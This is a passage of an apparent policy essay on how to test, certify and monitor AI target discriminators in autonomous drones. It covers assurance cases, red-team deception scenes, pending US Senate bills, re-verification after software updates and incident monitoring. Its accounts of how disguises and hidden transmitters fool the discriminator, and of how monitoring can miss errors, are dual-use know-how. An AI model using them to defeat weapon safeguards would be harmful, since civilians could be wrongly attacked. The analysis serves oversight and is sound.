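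A developer judging the evidence alone could wrongly pass or wrongly reject a discriminator. Passing it would bring Anthropic back a large customer, while continuing to refuse might please its staff and other customers. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on the evidence or on business interests.

Government certifiers have the best access but also the most obvious conflict of interest. The conflict could grow if Congress creates a separate command for drones, as the Senate Armed Services Committee proposes in its draft of the 2027 defence policy act. That command could end up testing drones that it had helped to buy and would itself use. A committee staffer quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) said the command would get "some test and evaluation authorities" and limited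 powers to buy equipment.

An evaluator with a security clearance is the most promising of the four, but only with access to the raw recordings. The scientists who reviewed the missile-defence test IFT-1A had only data that the contractors had processed. The evaluator's budget should also come from outside the weapons programme, and Congress should fix it before anyone knows the results. Fear of blame is harder to remove, since nobody will criticise an evaluator for rejecting a weapon that would have worked. Writing the scoring rule in advance helps because it leaves the evaluator less to decide.

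GAO played part of this role after IFT-1A. The Senate committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), would repeal the requirement for GAO to review missile-defence acquisition programmes. Congress could still ask for a particular review, but someone would have to know of a reason to ask for it.

Foreign inspectors would find it much harder to check software than to count missiles, because the software's owner can replace it minutes after they leave. They could record a hash of the tested software, which is a short string calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of the file changes. Comparing it with the hash from a randomly chosen drone would show whether that drone held the tested software, without revealing the code. Inspectors would still need confidence that the drone was reporting the file it actually runs, which is a difficult problem. An ally whose roads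 the drones will fly over has a good reason to attempt such checks, and could also supply ordinary local vehicles for the trial.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case divides its main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The author also writes down what finding would defeat each smaller claim, preferably before the results arrive. For the drone over farmland, the main claim is that it makes at most 1 false engagement in 1,000 attacks, and a simple case might divide this into four smaller claims.

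| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error: the weapon almost never attacks undisguised civilian vehicles | No attacks in 38,090 independent encounters | The flights covered only a few roads, so the encounters were much alike |
| Deceived error: it rarely attacks civilian vehicles that an enemy has disguised | No attacks in 385 scenes built by the red team | A trick allowed by the threat model works repeatedly |
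| Operating limits: it attacks only over the stated farmland, by day, from April to September | Flights on which testers tried to lure it outside those limits, including with false navigation signals | One attack outside the limits |
| Monitoring: its owners would notice a rise in errors within two weeks | An unarmed exercise in which testers secretly installed a worse version and inspectors detected it | Inspectors cannot reach most strike sites |

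A full case would add a branch for missed targets. The branches on ordinary error and error under deception share one allowance for false engagements, and the trial tests them together against it.

Strong evidence in one branch cannot make up for a gap in another. In the trial's assumed mix, 1,000 vehicles include 891 ordinary civilian vehicles and 9 disguised ones, and the weapon attacks 70 real targets. Suppose it never attacks an ordinary vehicle, but a hidden transmitter makes it attack 30 per cent of the disguised ones. It then makes 2.7 wrong attacks for every 70 correct ones, so about 1 attack in 27 is wrong. Another million error-free tests on ordinary vehicles would not improve that figure, because the error rate for those vehicles is already zero. An average score across the four branches might still be 75 per cent for this weapon.

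Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If each of the four has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent. An authority that wants 95 per cent confidence in the main claim therefore needs more than 95 per cent confidence in each sub-claim, unless it can show that the same fault would make several of them false together.

Early tests of Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, show why operating limits need their own evidence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the system identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped to 30 per cent in snowfall. Those figures are too old to describe current software, but clear-weather results alone, however many, would not have warned a commander about the drop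 in snowfall.

### The Coons–Reed bill and the committee text

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a legal framework for such checks in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would verify each weapon before development and again before fielding. The director of the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, would separately have to ensure that the weapon "functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That duty would apply whichever acquisition route the weapon took, closing the loophole that worried GAO. Like the Pentagon's 2012 directive, the bill requires more than a trial can show.

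Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the senators introduced the bill on 8 June and that the Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act two days later. The committee's draft largely follows the senators' bill and adds substantial parts of another bill, by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

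| Provision | Coons–Reed bill | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Test office's duty regarding adaptive adversaries | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews before development and before fielding | Yes | Yes |
| Verification valid for three years | Yes | Not mentioned in either account |
| Similar variants treated as verified | Yes | Not mentioned in either account |
| Exception for systems found safer than supervised ones | Yes | Not mentioned in either account |
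| Repository of incidents | No | Yes |

The accounts from the Arms Control Association and Just Security leave out the three provisions. That doesn't prove that the committee dropped them, but it is safest to attribute them only to the original bill.

The exception would matter most for fully autonomous weapons. It covers a weapon that no human operator continuously monitors if the Secretary of Defense reviews it and finds it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. As with the comparison with human crews, the standard would be easier to meet if the alternatives were poor.

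An excepted weapon would also lose most of the bill's safeguards, because the exception removes it from the general policy and from the review rules, including the three-year limit. The test office's duty covers only systems under the general policy, so on a literal reading it would not apply to the weapon either. The weapon with the least human supervision would then have the weakest legal requirement for re-testing. The drafters may not have intended this, and a short amendment could fix it.

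Neither text is known to contain an error rate. According to Just Security, a separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the Secretary waive a ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators doing a similar job. The committee adopted a similar ban without the waiver or its error-rate condition. The committee also proposed giving the test office more work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

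None of this seems to have become law by early December 2026. A vote to take up the Senate's defence act failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows a new attempt on 27 July. On 22 October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the act. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists drafts and amendments but no compromise between the two chambers. Such compromises usually pass in December or January, so the final wording may be settled soon.

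The House draft is less specific. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons with rules on testing and on keeping records that auditors can follow, and to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Both chambers' drafts include some form of incident reporting, so it probably has a better chance of becoming law than the more detailed rules on verification. LawAI notes that the 2026 defence act already ordered a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses.

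### Whether three years is too long

Under the Coons–Reed bill, the Secretary "shall treat" a verification as valid for three years. A fixed term has some merit because it forces officials to re-examine weapons they might otherwise leave approved indefinitely. The bill would also require new verification of weapons that the Pentagon had reviewed or exempted under its own directive.

But Russian jamming took about six weeks to eliminate nearly all of the Excalibur shell's accuracy, and three years is 26 times as long. Even if decoys change more slowly, a result against the tricks of early 2027 would be weak evidence of how the discriminator would perform against those of late 2029.

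A software update can make the evidence out of date even if the enemy does nothing. Retraining a model to recognise one new decoy changes the weights it uses for every other object, so it may mistake a lorry it used to classify correctly. Adding a sentence to a general-purpose model's instructions can have the same effect. The bill treats a "substantially similar" variant of a verified system as verified, but it does not define the phrase. Two versions with the same name, the same purpose and nearly identical code might respond differently to the same painted bus.

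The bill requires "appropriate" tests of changes and lets the test office order a new trial of the whole system. The military must also watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing. However, no provision ends a verification early after a failed re-test, so a weapon that fails in its second year could remain officially verified until the end of its third.

Better rules would make the verification lapse after a fixed period or after certain events, whichever came first. For the drone over farmland, these events might include:

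- the enemy capturing a working drone or stealing its software, since the threat model assumes that it has neither
- a new kind of decoy or disguise appearing that the red team has not tried
- any change to the model, its instructions, its firing threshold or its sensors
- a move to different countryside, or a large change in the mix of vehicles on the roads.

If the evidence lapsed, the army could keep using the drones by returning to human approval for each attack while testers checked the change. If only the sensor's lens had changed, the testers might need no more than a few days of flights.

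Re-testing after a software update should begin with the old recordings. The custodian can run the new version on all 38,475 civilian encounters from the trial and examine every verdict that changed. If no verdict changed, the two versions disagree on no more than about 1 in 12,800 such encounters, at 95 per cent confidence. This check would take little time or money, but it works only if the developer has never seen the recordings. Even then, the custodian should keep adding new ones, because the developer learns a little about what the set contains from each round of results.

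The recordings are much weaker evidence about how a new version handles deception. The red team designed its tricks to defeat the old version, and the new one may have different weaknesses. A new search of 400 scenes, followed by 385 measured scenes with disguised vehicles, would take about eight working weeks at 20 scenes a day. If the developer issued an update every month, each version would be replaced before its tests were finished. The army would have to keep using the tested version, even when a newer one scores better on ordinary tests, or accept smaller re-tests and a weaker claim about reliability.

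Freezing a version may be difficult if the model runs on the supplier's computers. Just Security reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company responded by removing access for everyone. A weapon would need its own stored copy of the tested version, with a hash to prove the copy was the right one.

### Monitoring without trusting the damage reports

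The committee's incident repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help engineers find faults that several units had each seen once. But people can only report incidents they recognise. Haun long counted his attack on the barn in Kosovo as a success, so it would never have appeared in such a repository. Just Security adds that few of the Senate bills specifically require reports of harm to civilians.

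Unrecognised errors can greatly weaken a suspension rule. Suppose the army will suspend the drone after three confirmed false engagements in its first 500 attacks. A weapon exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would reach three only about 1.4 per cent of the time, and a weapon ten times worse would do so about 88 per cent of the time. The rule would distinguish well between these two weapons if somebody detected every error, as both figures assume.

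If inspectors can visit only 100 of the 500 sites, chosen at random, the chance that they confirm three errors by the worse weapon falls to about 8 per cent. If the army instead suspended the drone after one confirmed error at those 100 sites, it would catch the worse weapon 63 per cent of the time, but it would also suspend a weapon exactly at the limit about 10 per cent of the time. The promise to suspend should therefore depend on both the number of sites inspected and the number of errors found.

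Where inspectors cannot reach the sites, the army can test the discriminator on vehicles whose identity it already knows. It could park its own lorries, buses and disguised vehicles in territory it controls, then fly the drone over them unarmed each week. A rise in errors would show that something had changed, without the need for damage reports. The red team would need to copy the enemy's latest methods for these flights, or the test would only measure how well the discriminator handles older forms of deception.

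The drone's logs could provide another warning. If the share of vehicles scoring just below the firing threshold doubles in a week, the operators should find out why. The committee text would help because it requires systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. But a very good disguise would not show up in the logs, because its score would look like an ordinary tank's.

Reports from hospitals, local residents and watchdogs such as Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, don't depend on the drone's footage, so they can reveal a false engagement that the army counted as a success. But an enemy can invent such reports, particularly if it knows that a few will ground the weapon. Inspectors therefore need to check them against other evidence, such as the drone's position at the time or wreckage at the site.

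### A promise that outsiders could check

Anthropic's refusal named neither a standard nor a judge. A company that wanted outsiders to be able to hold it to a conditional promise might publish something like this, with figures chosen beforehand:

> The company will let version V of its model select targets without human approval once evaluator E reports that the version has met the published limits on false engagements and missed targets. The permission covers tanks and self-propelled guns on open farmland during the day. It lapses after six months, or sooner if anyone changes the model or its instructions, or if E finds that the enemy has a working copy. If E confirms more false engagements than the published rule allows, no new autonomous missions may begin until E has investigated and reported again.

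Publishing the threshold before testing would keep either side from changing it to suit the results. The company could not demand an error rate of 1 in 10,000 after the weapon had achieved 1 in 1,000, and the military could not propose a lower standard after a disappointing trial. For this to work, the company must be bound to say yes if the weapon passes. Anthropic's separate condition about guardrails would also need to be set out in advance, with a list of which rules must exist and who confirms that they do.

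The government and the company should both accept the evaluator, E, before the trial, and neither should be able to replace it afterwards, so that they don't argue about whose test counts. Most of the company's staff would never see the classified details, but E could send them a short notice with the version tested, the number of scenes, the errors of each kind and the verdict. If the threat model has to stay secret, the company and the government could publish its hash. Cleared auditors could then confirm later that nobody had removed a difficult decoy from the list.

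The limits on place and target type restrict the permission to what the evidence covers. They also make breaches easier to identify, since an attack on a lorry in a town would clearly fall outside the terms. The company probably could not detect such an attack itself on a classified network, so E would need the right to inspect the logs.

Withdrawal should not have to wait for a final official finding, because the official process can be slow. Early in the 2026 war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Just Security reported in the summer that the Pentagon had still not publicly completed its investigation. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. A temporary suspension, triggered by credible evidence and reviewed by E within a few weeks, would be more useful than a permanent withdrawal that depends on an official finding that might take a year.

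### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Many people would object that no supplier should have this much say over a country's weapons. Voters can remove a government that defends them badly, but not a company's chief executive. Modern weapons also contain parts from dozens of firms, and if each firm reserved the right to judge how the military used its part, planning an operation would become nearly impossible. The appeals court's worry about AI models shutting down mid-operation is serious, because soldiers could die while a company considered whether its conditions still held.

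A veto by one company may also achieve little, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI. According to Just Security, a Pentagon official has since sworn that a version of xAI's Grok contributed to work in Maven during a 96-hour period in which US forces used over 2,000 munitions against targets in Iran. The official was describing targeting support, not fully autonomous weapons. If the supplier with the strictest conditions leaves, the military may end up using a less reliable model with no conditions.

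These objections are stronger against a company that can change its mind at any time or switch off a deployed system than against a condition that both sides accepted before signing the contract. Companies may ordinarily decide what to sell and for which uses, and here the evaluator, not the chief executive, would decide whether the weapon had passed. The contract could rule out remote shutdown and let missions already under way continue with human approval for each attack. The government could still reject those terms and buy elsewhere.

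Congress is a better place for the final veto, and the exception in the Coons–Reed bill would give it one. But the bill requires the Secretary to tell the committees only the weapon's intended use, not its test results. Members would have 30 days to object, but without error rates they would have little basis for a decision. The Secretary could attach the assurance case to the notice, classified if necessary, along with the evaluator's own account of what would defeat it.
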